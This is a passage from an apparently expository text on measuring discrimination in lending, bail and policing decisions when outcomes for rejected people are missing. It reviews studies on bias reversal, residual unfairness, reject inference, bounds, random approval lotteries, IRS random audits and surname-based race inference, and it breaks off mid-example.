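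Arnold and colleagues estimated those two averages from the most lenient judges. As in the earlier study, judges at a given court and time saw a roughly similar mix of defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the pattern to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The estimated average misconduct risk was 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

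Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, after adjustment for court and time. The researchers attributed 4.2 points of this gap, or 62 percent, to discrimination and the rest to differences in misconduct risk. Two other ways of extending the pattern gave 5.4 points, or 79 percent. By the lower estimate, 87 percent of judges discriminated against Black defendants.

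These figures do not depend heavily on the imaginary judge. If white defendants' average risk is 34.6 percent, Black defendants' average risk would have to be 51.6 percent for the discrimination estimate to fall to zero. That gap would be nearly twice the one the researchers estimated. They also calculated limits on discrimination without extending the pattern. Based on judges who release 90 percent of defendants, those limits are 4 and 7 points.

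As in the earlier bail study, racial differences in policing could make the estimate too low. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

To separate the causes, the researchers then modeled how judges decide. Marginal white defendants had a 65.1 percent risk of misconduct, compared with 57.6 percent for marginal Black defendants, which suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. The evidence for a stricter standard is modest because the gap has a standard error of 3.8 points.

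Arnold and colleagues also used the model to find evidence of statistical discrimination. Black defendants had a higher average risk, which lowered the chances of release even for those who would not have committed misconduct. Judges also had less precise information about Black defendants, which in this case reduced the disparity. A marginal outcome test can detect only the difference in standards. They therefore conclude that outcome tests miss important sources of discrimination, and that a judge who passes one may still treat defendants with the same misconduct potential unequally.

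### Whether accurate predictions can discriminate

The conclusion depends on a broad definition of discrimination. In the running example, the lender predicts accurately and treats applicants with the same repayment probability alike. Yet the formula from the New York study would attribute 18.5 points of the lender's 20-point approval gap to discrimination. The study's 62 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how much of the New York gap comes from prejudice.

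Many researchers, including Hull, would not call this lender biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision-makers should usually treat people equally when the best available estimates put them at equal risk. When groups have different risk distributions, they expect error rates to differ because of the same inframarginality that distorts average outcomes. To approve 83 percent of B's would-be repayers without better information, the lender would have to approve about 210 B applicants whose repayment probability is 0.75, while refusing every A applicant with that same repayment probability. It would expect to lose about 2,100 on those loans.

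*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) turns this view into a test by estimating each person's risk from all the information on file, including race, and comparing decisions for people with similar risk. Adjusting for risk keeps gaps caused by irrelevant rules visible, whereas a regression that adjusts separately for every item on file can hide them. For example, if a lender rejects people for lacking a diploma that has nothing to do with repayment, adjusting for diplomas hides the effect of that rule.

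This comparison would detect discrimination in two of the three lending cases.

| Case | Approval at equal risk | Would-be repayers approved, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Random refusals in B | Lower for B | 83% and 32% |
| Individual differences in B ignored | Lower for B | 83% and 0% |
| Accurate scores and a common cutoff | Equal | 83% and 64% |

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. Yet the model estimated that 2.7 percent of the white people carried weapons, compared with 1.5 percent of the black people and 1.7 percent of the Hispanic people. The gaps in frisk rates between groups at equal estimated risk were much larger than those from a regression that adjusted for all the recorded variables.

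The method still has to estimate the risk of people officers never frisked from the records of people they did frisk. This requires outcomes to be missing at random. If officers frisked people who gave suspicious answers, and nobody recorded those answers, the model would overestimate the risk of the people they did not frisk. The problem is worse for the lender that refuses everyone in B, because there are no outcomes from which to estimate risk in that group.

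The argument for the broader definition is that a refusal harms someone who would repay, even if the lender's prediction was reasonable. In the running example, the lender refuses 36 percent of such people in B and 17 percent in A. The argument against it is that the lender cannot tell them apart from those who would default. An equal-risk comparison is better for judging whether the lender applied a double standard, but passing it does not show that the lender's mistakes fall equally on the two groups. The gap in refusal rates among people who would repay is a better measure of that.

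### What a model learns from approved applicants

Missing outcomes also affect the next model, because the lender trains that model on the repayment outcomes it has. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that such a model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay given that a decision-maker approved them, rather than how likely applicants in general are to repay. The model can only extrapolate to the kinds of applicants nobody approves.

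One study examined a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the later outcome is known only for calls that staff decide to investigate. In a partly simulated version of the data, staff correctly screened out a large group of low-risk calls, but a model trained on the investigated calls overestimated the risk of many of the calls screened out. Testing the model on investigated calls did not reveal these errors, just as testing a lending model on borrowers would not reveal its errors about people the lender refused. In the real data, however, the model mostly agreed with staff about the calls they were confident in screening out.

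### How a prejudiced loan officer can produce a favourable model

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on a prejudiced person's decisions can favor the group that person was prejudiced against, although people often assume the model will share the prejudice.

Suppose 300 applicants from group A and 300 from group B have identical files. A loan officer interviews them and learns that, in each group, 100 have a repayment probability of 0.95, 100 have 0.85 and 100 have 0.75. The officer approves applicants from A with a probability of at least 0.85 but requires at least 0.90 from B. The lender records the repayments but nothing from the interviews, then trains a model that uses the file and the applicant's group.

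| What the model learns to predict | Records used | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Approved applicants | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The officer's approval | All applicants | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Repayment, with every denied applicant counted as a default | All applicants | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The true average is 0.85 in both groups. The first model overestimates both groups because the officer removed the weakest applicants, and it overestimates B more because the officer removed more of them from B. A lender that used this model to rank applicants or set interest rates would favour B. If the officer were less prejudiced, B's advantage would be smaller, a pattern Rambachan and Roth call *bias reversal*.

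The other two models draw on the same decisions as the first, but they inherit the officer's prejudice because each refusal lowers the value they learn for people like the refused applicant. In the first model, a refusal only removes that person from the data. An auditor therefore needs to know which label the company used and how it handled denied applicants in the data before guessing which way a model is biased.

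Rambachan and Roth proved that bias reversal occurs if outcomes are missing for people the decision-maker rejects, the decision-maker applies a stricter standard to one group, and the decision-maker uses relevant information that the model lacks. If the decision-maker had only the same information as the model, approved and rejected people with identical files would have the same probability of the outcome, and the selection would not distort the prediction.

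The result compares more and less prejudiced decision-makers, so it does not show that the resulting model is fair. For a model that excludes group membership, the result still holds if the other inputs reveal each applicant's group. Otherwise, the officer's prejudice against B may raise the predictions for A more than those for B.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with New York police stops. They kept only stops that had led to a search, hid the officers' stated reasons for stopping people, and deleted some of the searches to imitate officers with different degrees of prejudice. As the imitated prejudice against African Americans grew, a model trained on the remaining search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the other two kinds of model placed more there. The simulation shows that the mechanism can operate with realistic data, but it is no evidence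 of how often the required conditions occur, because the researchers built them in.

### How a fairness correction can leave a gap

In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) reach a more pessimistic result about companies that try to correct their models. A common correction sets a separate cutoff for each group so that the system approves the same share of people who would repay in each group. The company knows only whether past borrowers repaid, so it has to calculate those shares from past approvals.

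Suppose the lender used to approve everyone in A but required 0.85 from B. Its records contain all 890 people in A who would repay, but only 530 of the 830 in B. The lender now considers a cutoff of 0.85 for both groups. In its records, this cutoff would approve 83 percent of A's repayers and 100 percent of B's, so the new policy seems to favour B. To equalise the shares, the lender tightens its standard for B, approving everyone in B at 0.95 but only 74 percent of those at 0.85.

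| Policy | Repayers approved in the records, A and B | Repayers approved among all applicants, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff of 0.85 | 83% and 100% | 83% and 64% |
| After the correction | 83% and 83% | 83% and 53% |

After the correction, the gap is 30 points rather than 19. The records omit group B's weaker applicants, many of whom would have repaid, so the lender appears to approve a larger share of the group's creditworthy applicants than it does.

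Kallus and Zhou say that the old policy gave group A more *benefit of the doubt*, because it accepted A's creditworthy applicants at lower scores than B's. They prove that if this difference is large enough across the relevant range of cutoffs, the corrected system will disadvantage the same group as the old policy. For a given pair of cutoffs, the remaining gap equals

[M(A, records) − M(A, all)] − [M(B, records) − M(B, all)],

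where M is the share of would-be repayers that the system misses. In the example this is (17 − 17) − (17 − 47), or 30 points.

They also trained a model on New York police stops to decide whom to search. They adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group in the records. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the figure stayed at 11 percent for non-Hispanic white people but rose to 14 or 15 percent for black people and 20 percent for white Hispanic people. These estimates include people whom police never stopped, so they assume that within each race and police precinct, people in the stop records resemble other residents in every other characteristic the model uses.

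### Why the two results differ

Both results assume a past decision-maker who was stricter with one group, but they make different assumptions about what information the decision-maker had and what the company does next.

| | Rambachan and Roth | Kallus and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Information behind past decisions | Some of it is missing from the records | All of it is in the records, in the main interpretation |
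| Prediction for a given file | Too favourable, especially for the group facing the stricter standard | Correct |
| Fairness correction | None | Cutoffs that equalise approval among recorded repayers |
| Effect of past strictness towards B | The model favours B more | The corrected cutoffs can be too strict for B |

A lender could have both problems if its loan officers relied on interviews and it then equalised approval shares using their records. Its predictions would be too generous to B, and its cutoff for B might be too strict. An auditor could not tell which effect was larger without outcomes for denied applicants.

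Kallus and Zhou's assumption about information is usually more realistic when one automated system replaces another. The old system could use only its recorded inputs, so if the lender kept them all, the new model can use everything that affected past approvals. Borrowers' choices can still violate the assumption, for example if the safest applicants decline the lender's offer for a better one elsewhere.

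A fixed cutoff creates another problem. If the old system refused everyone in B below 0.85, the lender has no repayment records for those applicants, however complete its files are. In the last example, all its borrowers at 0.75 come from group A. To predict how B's applicants at 0.75 would repay, the lender has to assume that they would behave like A's, and it can't test that assumption with its own records.

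## Ways to recover the missing outcomes

To find out whether a lender wrongly denied people, an auditor needs some evidence of whether those people would have repaid. When several loan officers make the decisions, the lender's records contain some of this evidence, because lenient officers approve people whom strict ones would refuse. A single deployed rule doesn't allow this comparison. The lender in the running example refuses everyone with a repayment probability of 0.75, so it has no repayment outcomes for such applicants.

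The table lists six other sources of information, starting with the one that requires the strongest assumptions.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Complete files on all applicants | Nothing outside the files influenced approval |
| Expert agreement | Past decisions by several experts | Experts who agree are right |
| Earlier decision-makers | Past cases that went to lenient and strict people at random | The pattern continues beyond the most lenient person |
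| Cutoff changes and other lenders | An old policy change, or credit bureau records | The extra borrowers resemble the denied applicants |
| Bounds | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Random approval | A lender willing to make some loans it expects to lose money on | The draw was random |

The examples below use the common cutoff of 0.85. Each one estimates the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approved. The true share is 83 percent in group A and 64 percent in group B.

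### Predicting repayment from similar approved applicants

The cheapest method is to use approved applicants' records to predict how denied applicants would have repaid. Lenders call this reject inference and have long used it to build credit scores. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, adapted it to measure fairness. Measuring the approval gap this way takes three steps.

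1. Among approved applicants, fit a model that predicts repayment from the recorded characteristics x. Call its prediction μ(x).
2. Apply the model to the denied applicants, whose characteristics are also on file.
3. For each group, add up μ(x) over the approved applicants and divide by the sum over all applicants.

If the model is right, the sum for B's approved applicants is 200 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.85 = 530. The 400 denied applicants add 300, which brings the total to 830, and the approved applicants account for 64 percent of it.

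The method needs outcomes to be missing at random and every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval, a condition called positivity. People and software tend to violate different conditions. A loan officer may approve one of two applicants with identical files because of something in the interview, so outcomes are not missing at random. Software that uses only recorded inputs meets that condition but violates positivity, because it never approves anyone below the cutoff. The model then has to extrapolate from the outcomes of applicants who scored 0.85 and 0.95 to predict those of applicants who scored 0.75.

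A lender whose staff can override the software may violate both. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject applicants with a court judgment against them even though the software recommends approval.

Fortunately, moderate errors in the predictions have a fairly small effect on the result. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* derives the relationship

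measured share = true share × (1 − rε/φ),

where r is the group's refusal rate, ε is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among refused applicants, and φ is the proportion of the group that the auditor ends up counting as repayers. Suppose the model predicts 0.65 for B's denied applicants instead of 0.75. Then r is 0.4, ε is −0.10 and φ is 0.79, so the measured share is 67 percent instead of 64. The proportional error grows with the refusal rate, so the method is less reliable for a lender that refuses most people.

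Coston and colleagues tested their approach on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, comparing applicants from disadvantaged regions with everyone else. The bank had funded 44.9 percent of the applications, and 2.0 percent of those loans defaulted within five months. Because the outcomes for unfunded applications were unknown, the researchers generated artificial decisions and defaults from models of the real ones. Checking a scoring model only on funded applicants made the gap between the groups' average scores look smaller than it was among all applicants. Filling in the missing outcomes before training helped them find models with smaller gaps and similar accuracy.

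This result is good evidence against auditing funded loans alone, but weak evidence that the predictions would be accurate for applicants who were actually refused. A model of approved loans generated the artificial defaults, so funded and unfunded applicants with identical files automatically had the same risk.

Kozodoi and colleagues ran a harder test. They had data from a small-loan lender that had approved some applicants at random, so they could check each method on people the lender would normally have refused. Reject inference improved the scoring models only modestly, and tests on previously accepted clients gave misleading results. Correcting the evaluation of a model was more useful than correcting its training. To correct the evaluation, they drew many possible sets of outcomes for the rejected applicants from assumed default probabilities and averaged the model's performance over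 the draws. Using this evaluation to decide how many people to accept raised estimated profit by about 8 percent.

An auditor who cannot rule out unrecorded factors can test how strong they would have to be to change the result. Jung and colleagues add this check to risk-adjusted regression, their method for comparing decisions at equal estimated risk. They suppose that decision-makers saw an unrecorded factor that affected both their decisions and the outcomes, then recalculate the gap between groups for factors of different strengths. They still found that New York police frisked black and Hispanic people more readily after allowing for substantial unrecorded factors.

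We can apply the same check to the running example. If A's denied applicants would repay at 75 percent, as predicted, B's would have to repay at 27 percent for the approval gap to disappear. An auditor might reasonably doubt the prediction of 75 percent for B and still be confident that the true rate is above 27 percent.

### Treating expert agreement as an outcome

Positivity fails when every decision-maker refuses the same kind of case. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using that agreement to fill in missing outcomes. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are on record for every case. If the model gives a case less than a 5 percent chance of a favourable decision, they assign it the outcome the experts evidently expected. In lending, the auditor would record a default for any applicant whom nearly every loan officer would refuse. This gives more labels for training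 or testing a model.

They tried this on 83,311 referrals to the Allegheny County hotline from 2010 to 2014. In the partly simulated data, adding the calls that staff confidently screened out corrected the model's inflated risk estimates for those calls. In the real data it made little difference, because staff were rarely that confident about screening out a call.

Usually only one expert sees each case, so agreement between experts is hard to measure. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate it indirectly by calculating how much each expert's past decisions contribute to the model's prediction for a case. If the prediction is confident and draws on many experts' decisions, they infer that the experts would agree. They warn that experts may agree because of a shared mistake or bias, which the recorded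 data alone cannot rule out.

When used to audit denials, the method comes close to assuming that the denials were correct. Suppose all the lender's officers refuse applicants at 0.75. The auditor would record 600 defaults, although 450 of those people would have repaid. The lender would appear to have approved 100 percent of would-be repayers in both groups. The problem is worse with a single automated rule, because its decisions are always unanimous, whether or not they are right.

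### Extrapolating from earlier decision-makers

If people made the decisions before the software did, their records may contain the variation in leniency that the software lacks. Suppose the lender used to assign applications to officers at random. One officer approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from group B, and 88.3 percent of those approved repaid. A more lenient officer approved 800 of 1,000, and 85.0 percent repaid. Extending a straight line through these two points gives a repayment rate of 81.7 percent for an officer who would approve everyone, which implies 817 would-be repayers per 1,000 applicants. The software approves 530 of them, or 65 percent, close to the true figure of 64 percent.

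The small error comes from the shape of the line. If the auditor had plotted the number of repayments instead of the repayment rate, the line would have reached the correct total of 830. With real data, nobody knows which shape is right, and the choice matters more when the most lenient officer approves a smaller share of applicants.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, used this kind of extrapolation to audit and rebuild an algorithm. Their earlier New York study had measured discrimination by bail judges. Here they examined a linear risk score, which adds up weighted facts about a defendant's charge and criminal record. They defined algorithmic discrimination as the difference in average scores between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. For a linear score this difference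 is

Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … ,

where β is the weight the algorithm gives to an input, and Γ is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and a conviction adds 20 points to the predicted risk. That input then adds 2 points to the gap.

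The auditor can read the weights from the algorithm, but the Γ values also depend on how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Arnold and colleagues estimated the Γ values in three steps.

1. For each judge, they calculated the release rate and, among released defendants, the misconduct rate and how it related to race and to each of 12 inputs.
2. They extended each of these patterns across judges to a release rate of 100 percent. Some judges already released 85 percent or more.
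3. They used the extended values to calculate Γ for each input.

This method does not assume, as comparisons of marginal defendants do, that lenient judges would release everyone whom strict judges would release. To remove the discrimination, the researchers subtracted Γ from each input for Black defendants and trained a new score on the adjusted inputs.

| Algorithm | Gap in predicted risk at equal misconduct potential | Change in mean squared error |
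|---|---|---|
| Conventional, trained on released defendants | 2.5 points higher for Black defendants | – |
| Corrected for missing outcomes only | Almost unchanged | About −12.5% |
| Corrected for missing outcomes, with adjusted inputs | None | −12.1% |

Arnold and colleagues call the final result a rare "free lunch" because the new score is both fairer and more accurate than the conventional one. In this setting, though, the missing outcomes mattered much more for accuracy than for fairness. Recovering them made the score more accurate but no fairer. Adjusting the inputs then closed the gap and reduced accuracy slightly. When the researchers adjusted the inputs using released defendants alone, the remaining gap was also small and statistically insignificant.

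That may not carry over to lending. New York judges released 72 percent of defendants, so the method had to extrapolate only a fairly short distance. Commonwealth Bank funded fewer than half of its applications. If a lender like that had no officer who approved nearly everyone, an auditor's estimates would depend heavily on the curve chosen for the extrapolation. Old records also cover only past applicants, and an online platform may attract different people from the branches it replaced.

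### Cutoff changes and loans from other lenders

Arnold and colleagues suggest that auditors could also use policy or price changes that are unrelated to applicants' risk. This would work even if software had made every decision. Suppose the lender used a cutoff of 0.75 through June and 0.85 from July. Its loans before July include borrowers who scored 0.75, and their repayment rate is an estimate for applicants with the same score whom it has refused since.

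Outcomes from before a cutoff change can mislead an auditor if the reason for the change also affects repayment. For example, if the lender raised its cutoff because it expected a recession, the earlier borrowers probably repaid more often than the later applicants would have. A change that reached some regions before others is more informative, because the regions still using the old cutoff supply outcomes from the same months. Either way, the auditor learns only about people whose scores fall between the two cutoffs.

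A price change can help fill a different gap in the records, the missing outcomes of people who were approved but declined the loan. Most of the people the US personal-loan platform approved declined its offers. If the lender cut its interest rate for reasons unrelated to risk, more of them would accept, and the auditor could see how they repay. But the lower rate might itself reduce defaults, so the auditor would have to separate that effect from the effect of having different borrowers.

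Another possibility is to follow denied applicants to other lenders through credit bureau records. Suppose 100 of B's 400 denied applicants borrow elsewhere and 85 of them repay. If the other 300 would also repay at 85 percent, the lender approved 61 percent of B's would-be repayers. But that rate may not apply to the other 300, because the second lender chose the 100 people it lent to, perhaps because it knew something favourable about them. The credit bureau records therefore have the same selective labels problem.

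The auditor can safely use only the 100 known outcomes. B then has between 615 and 915 would-be repayers, so the lender approved between 58 and 86 percent of them. Even this range treats the two loans as equivalent, though someone who repaid a small, cheap loan might have defaulted on a larger or more expensive one.

### Calculating bounds

When no source of extra outcomes is convincing, the auditor can calculate the results under every possible assumption about the denied applicants. Without any assumption, the ranges for the two groups overlap, as the previous section showed, so the auditor cannot tell which group the gap disfavours.

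Modest assumptions can narrow these ranges considerably. The table adds them one at a time.

| Assumed repayment rate among denied applicants | Share approved in A | Share approved in B | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 79 to 100% | 57 to 100% | 43 points in A's favour to 21 in B's |
| 0 to 85% | 81 to 100% | 61 to 100% | 39 points in A's favour to 19 in B's |
| 50 to 85% | 81 to 88% | 61 to 73% | 9 to 27 points in A's favour |

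The upper limit of 85 percent rests on the assumption that denied applicants would have done no better than borrowers at the cutoff, which follows if the score ranks people in roughly the right order. The lower limit, not the upper, establishes the direction of the gap, and any value above about 30 percent would have been enough. Presenting the results this way lets the lender and its critics see exactly which assumption they disagree about.

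Bounds can also show whether another system would make fewer errors for both groups without widening the gap between their overall approval rates. The comparison depends on the missing outcomes, but Liu and colleagues prove that the auditor needs to check only the case where every missing outcome agrees with the existing system's decision. All the unobserved people it would refuse then count as defaulters. This assumption is the most favourable to the existing system, so an alternative that still does better would do so whatever the missing outcomes are.

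Suppose loan officers once approved 60 of 100 applicants with a certain kind of file, and 54 of them repaid. New software refuses everyone with such a file. If we count the other 40 as defaulters, the software wrongly refuses 54 people, while a system that approved all 100 would wrongly approve only 46. If some of the 40 would have repaid, the software wrongly refuses even more people.

This method counts approving a defaulter and refusing a repayer as equally serious errors. The lender in the running example loses 85 on the first and forgoes only 15 on the second, so it would lose an average of 31 per loan if 54 percent of borrowers repaid. Showing that a system makes more errors than necessary therefore doesn't show that it gives up profit. Liu and colleagues are working on versions that measure errors differently.

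The method also requires the records to contain both repaid and defaulted loans for every kind of applicant, and a strict cutoff violates this. If the only records came from the lender's own rule, the auditor would fill in a default for all 600 people the rule refused. No system that approved any of them could then look better than the lender's rule. The method is more useful when the records come from human decisions or from an older system with a different rule.

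### Approving some denied applicants at random

The most reliable method is to approve some of the people the system would deny, chosen by lottery. Their repayment rate is then an unbiased estimate for everyone in the lottery. The table shows what happens if the lender in the running example approves a random 10 percent of the people it would normally deny.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Denied under the normal rule | 200 | 400 |
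| Approved by lottery | 20 | 40 |
| Expected repayments | 15 | 30 |
| Expected loss to the lender | 200 | 400 |
| Standard error of the repayment rate | 9.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Standard error of the share of would-be repayers approved | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |

The 60 loans lose an expected 600, or 7.5 percent of the 8,000 that the lender expects to earn on its normal loans. The estimate for B's denied applicants has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily come out at 65 or 85 percent. This error has a limited effect on the share of would-be repayers approved, which is what the auditor mainly wants, because most of the numbers behind that share are already known. The estimated gap in that share is 19 points, with a standard error of about 3 and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 14 to 25 points. Sixty loans are therefore enough to establish which group the gap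 disfavours, which the bounds could not do without an assumption.

The lender can also profit from the lottery if the results reveal a better way to select borrowers. In an earlier example, extra information split applicants with a 0.75 chance of repaying into halves with chances of 0.95 and 0.55. Suppose the lender already collects this information but does not use it. In a sample of 60, the halves' repayment rates would differ by about 40 percentage points, with a standard error of 10, so the lender would very probably notice. Approving the stronger half would then add 3,000 to its expected profit from each group of 2,000 applicants, five times the cost of the lottery.

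A lender could vary the chance of approval, randomly approving one in five applicants just below the cutoff, where loans lose little, and one in fifty of those far below it. The auditor would then count each borrower from the first group as five applicants and each from the second as fifty. This reduces the cost but makes the estimates for the weakest applicants noisier, because a few borrowers represent many applicants.

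Random approval also makes the prediction method valid. Liu and colleagues point out that if a lender approves each applicant with a probability that depends only on recorded characteristics, outcomes are missing at random by design. Every applicant must still have some chance of approval, because a lender that flips a coin for applicants above the cutoff and refuses everyone below it would learn nothing about the people below.

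### Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already audits a random sample of taxpayers for research, with some types of taxpayer more heavily represented than others. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. The research audits made up about 2 percent of audited returns for the 2014 tax year. Most audits target returns that look suspicious, so the agency learns about underreporting mainly from people it already suspected.

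Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used nearly 72,000 random audits to find out why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. They estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not use race to select audits. Much of the difference arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS chooses most EITC audits automatically, and it audits Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

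The researchers could not use the ordinary audits to test a different selection rule, because it would pick people the agency had never examined. With the random audits, they could simulate alternative rules and see how much unpaid tax each would detect. A rule that targeted overclaimed refundable credits selected Black EITC claimants more often than others, while one that targeted the largest total underreporting selected them less often.

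The difference arises because Black and non-Black claimants tend to underreport in different ways. The EITC claimants with the most unpaid tax are those who hide business income, and they are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits are only part of what they owe, so a rule focused on credits ranks them too low. Returns from Black claimants seem more likely to break the rules about which children a taxpayer may claim, which directly inflates the credit.

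The choice of target explains much of the disparity, as it did with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. Elzayn and colleagues also found that Black claimants faced more audits than their overclaimed credits would justify, which suggests that the prediction model adds to the disparity. This evidence is more tentative because the real model is confidential and they could not publish its details. Changing the target while auditing the same number of EITC claimants would detect more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more because business income is harder to check than a claimed child.

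Random selection here let the researchers measure a gap, identify a cause, and test a remedy before anyone deployed it.

### When the lender keeps retraining its model

An audit is usually a single event, but lenders retrain their models repeatedly, which corrects some errors. If a model overestimates a group's creditworthiness, the lender approves its members, more of them default than predicted, and those defaults become training data for the next model. Retraining doesn't correct an underestimate in the same way, because the lender refuses the group's members and never collects the repayment data that would reveal the error.

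The lender in the earlier example underestimates everyone in group B by 0.05 and so refuses the 400 applicants with a true repayment probability of 0.85. However often it retrains, its records contain no repayments from people like them. A 10 percent lottery would produce 40 such loans per round, and 85 percent of them should be repaid instead of the predicted 80. One round could not reliably distinguish the two rates, because the standard error would be 5.6 points. After five rounds the lender would have 200 loans and a standard error of 2.5 points, and it could begin to detect the mistake. These loans break even on average, so the lender would lose money only on the weaker applicants in the lottery.

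*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* simulates a lender that learns from its own decisions over many rounds. Each applicant has a credit score from 1 to 10. Repaying a loan raises the score by one, defaulting lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The paper compares several learning algorithms, each starting with resources of 1,000.

| Algorithm | Average approval gap among would-be repayers | Reward |
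|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward only | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three algorithms that measure fairness or impose constraints using approved cases | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Fairness algorithm that sees every applicant's label | 5 points | 1,157 |
| New algorithm | 3 points | 1,246 |
| New algorithm, but refusing the weakest applicants outright | 5 points | 1,326 |

The three algorithms in the second row behaved much like the one that ignored fairness, because the gap they were designed to reduce is always zero among approved applicants. The new algorithm predicts the missing labels and approves people with some randomness. A penalty applies when approved and refused applicants become too different, which keeps the algorithm collecting outcomes from weaker applicants.

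The new algorithm closed the gap but gave up about 60 percent of the gain that the reward-maximising one made above the initial 1,000. The need to learn was probably not the main reason for this loss, since the algorithm that could see every label earned even less. The simulation is too simple to predict how much a real lender would lose. Its most useful result is in the last row, where the algorithm still kept the gap small even though it never lent to applicants if it gave them less than a 25 percent chance of approval.

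### Lending to people who may default

A lottery loan can harm the borrower. In the running example, 15 of the 60 borrowers are likely to default. They will owe money they cannot repay, and their credit records will suffer, as in the simulation. The lender refuses more applicants from group B, so ten of the 15 will come from the group the audit is meant to help. A lender that makes a loan mainly to see whether it fails is also using the borrower as a source of data.

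Refusing loans also harms people who would have repaid them. The normal rule turns away 450 such people to avoid 150 defaults, and three quarters of the lottery's borrowers would benefit from credit they asked for and could handle. The objection is therefore weak for applicants just below the cutoff. It is much stronger for someone with a repayment probability of 0.30, whom the loan is more likely to hurt than help. A lender can reasonably exclude such people from the lottery, and an auditor can use bounds for them instead.

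The lender could also protect borrowers by writing off defaulted lottery loans and not reporting them to credit bureaus. But if it announced this in advance, borrowers would have less reason to repay, and the results would no longer show whether they would repay an ordinary loan. The lender would have to decide on the write-offs privately before the lottery and tell borrowers only after a default. That would protect borrowers' finances, but the lender would be experimenting on them without telling them the terms.

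A random tax audit burdens people whom nobody suspects, and the IRS typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund until the audit ends. Randomly releasing defendants whom a judge considers dangerous would put the risk on possible victims, who have no say. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* acknowledges that deploying a policy to learn from it may be infeasible when the consequences are serious. In those settings, auditors will usually have to work with past differences between decision-makers, or with bounds.

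## Group labels, loan maturity and sample size

An outcome test for racial discrimination requires each borrower's race, which US lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not know. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, generally forbid lenders to ask. Mortgage lenders are the main exception, because another law requires them to record race. Auditors of other loans have to infer it, and their errors can hide a real difference in outcomes between groups or produce a false one.

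### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which US regulators also use. It combines census figures on the racial make-up of each surname with figures on where people of each race live. For someone with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

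where the sum runs over all races r′. Suppose for simplicity that everyone is either Black or white.

1. In the surname table, 40 percent of people with the borrower's surname are Black and 60 percent are white.
2. The borrower's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans.
3. Multiplying gives 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 for white.
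4. Dividing by the total gives a probability of 1.6 / 2.2, or 73 percent, that the borrower is Black.

The third step assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give a counterexample. The census puts people of Indian, Chinese and Korean descent in one Asian category, and an Asian person named Gupta is more likely than others in that category to live in the eastern United States.

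The auditor can then give each borrower the single most likely label, so the borrower above counts as Black. Alternatively, the auditor can use the probabilities as weights, so the same borrower counts as 0.73 of a Black borrower and 0.27 of a white one. The fintech audit by Coots and colleagues used weights for its main results and single labels as a check, and the results were similar. The audit inferred gender from first names.

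### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose 91 percent of borrowers in group B repay and 85 percent in group A, a true gap of 6 points. Of the borrowers the auditor labels B, 70 percent really belong to B, and of those the auditor labels A, 95 percent really belong to A. The auditor then sees these repayment rates:

- labelled B: 0.70 × 91 + 0.30 × 85 = 89.2 percent
- labelled A: 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 91 = 85.3 percent

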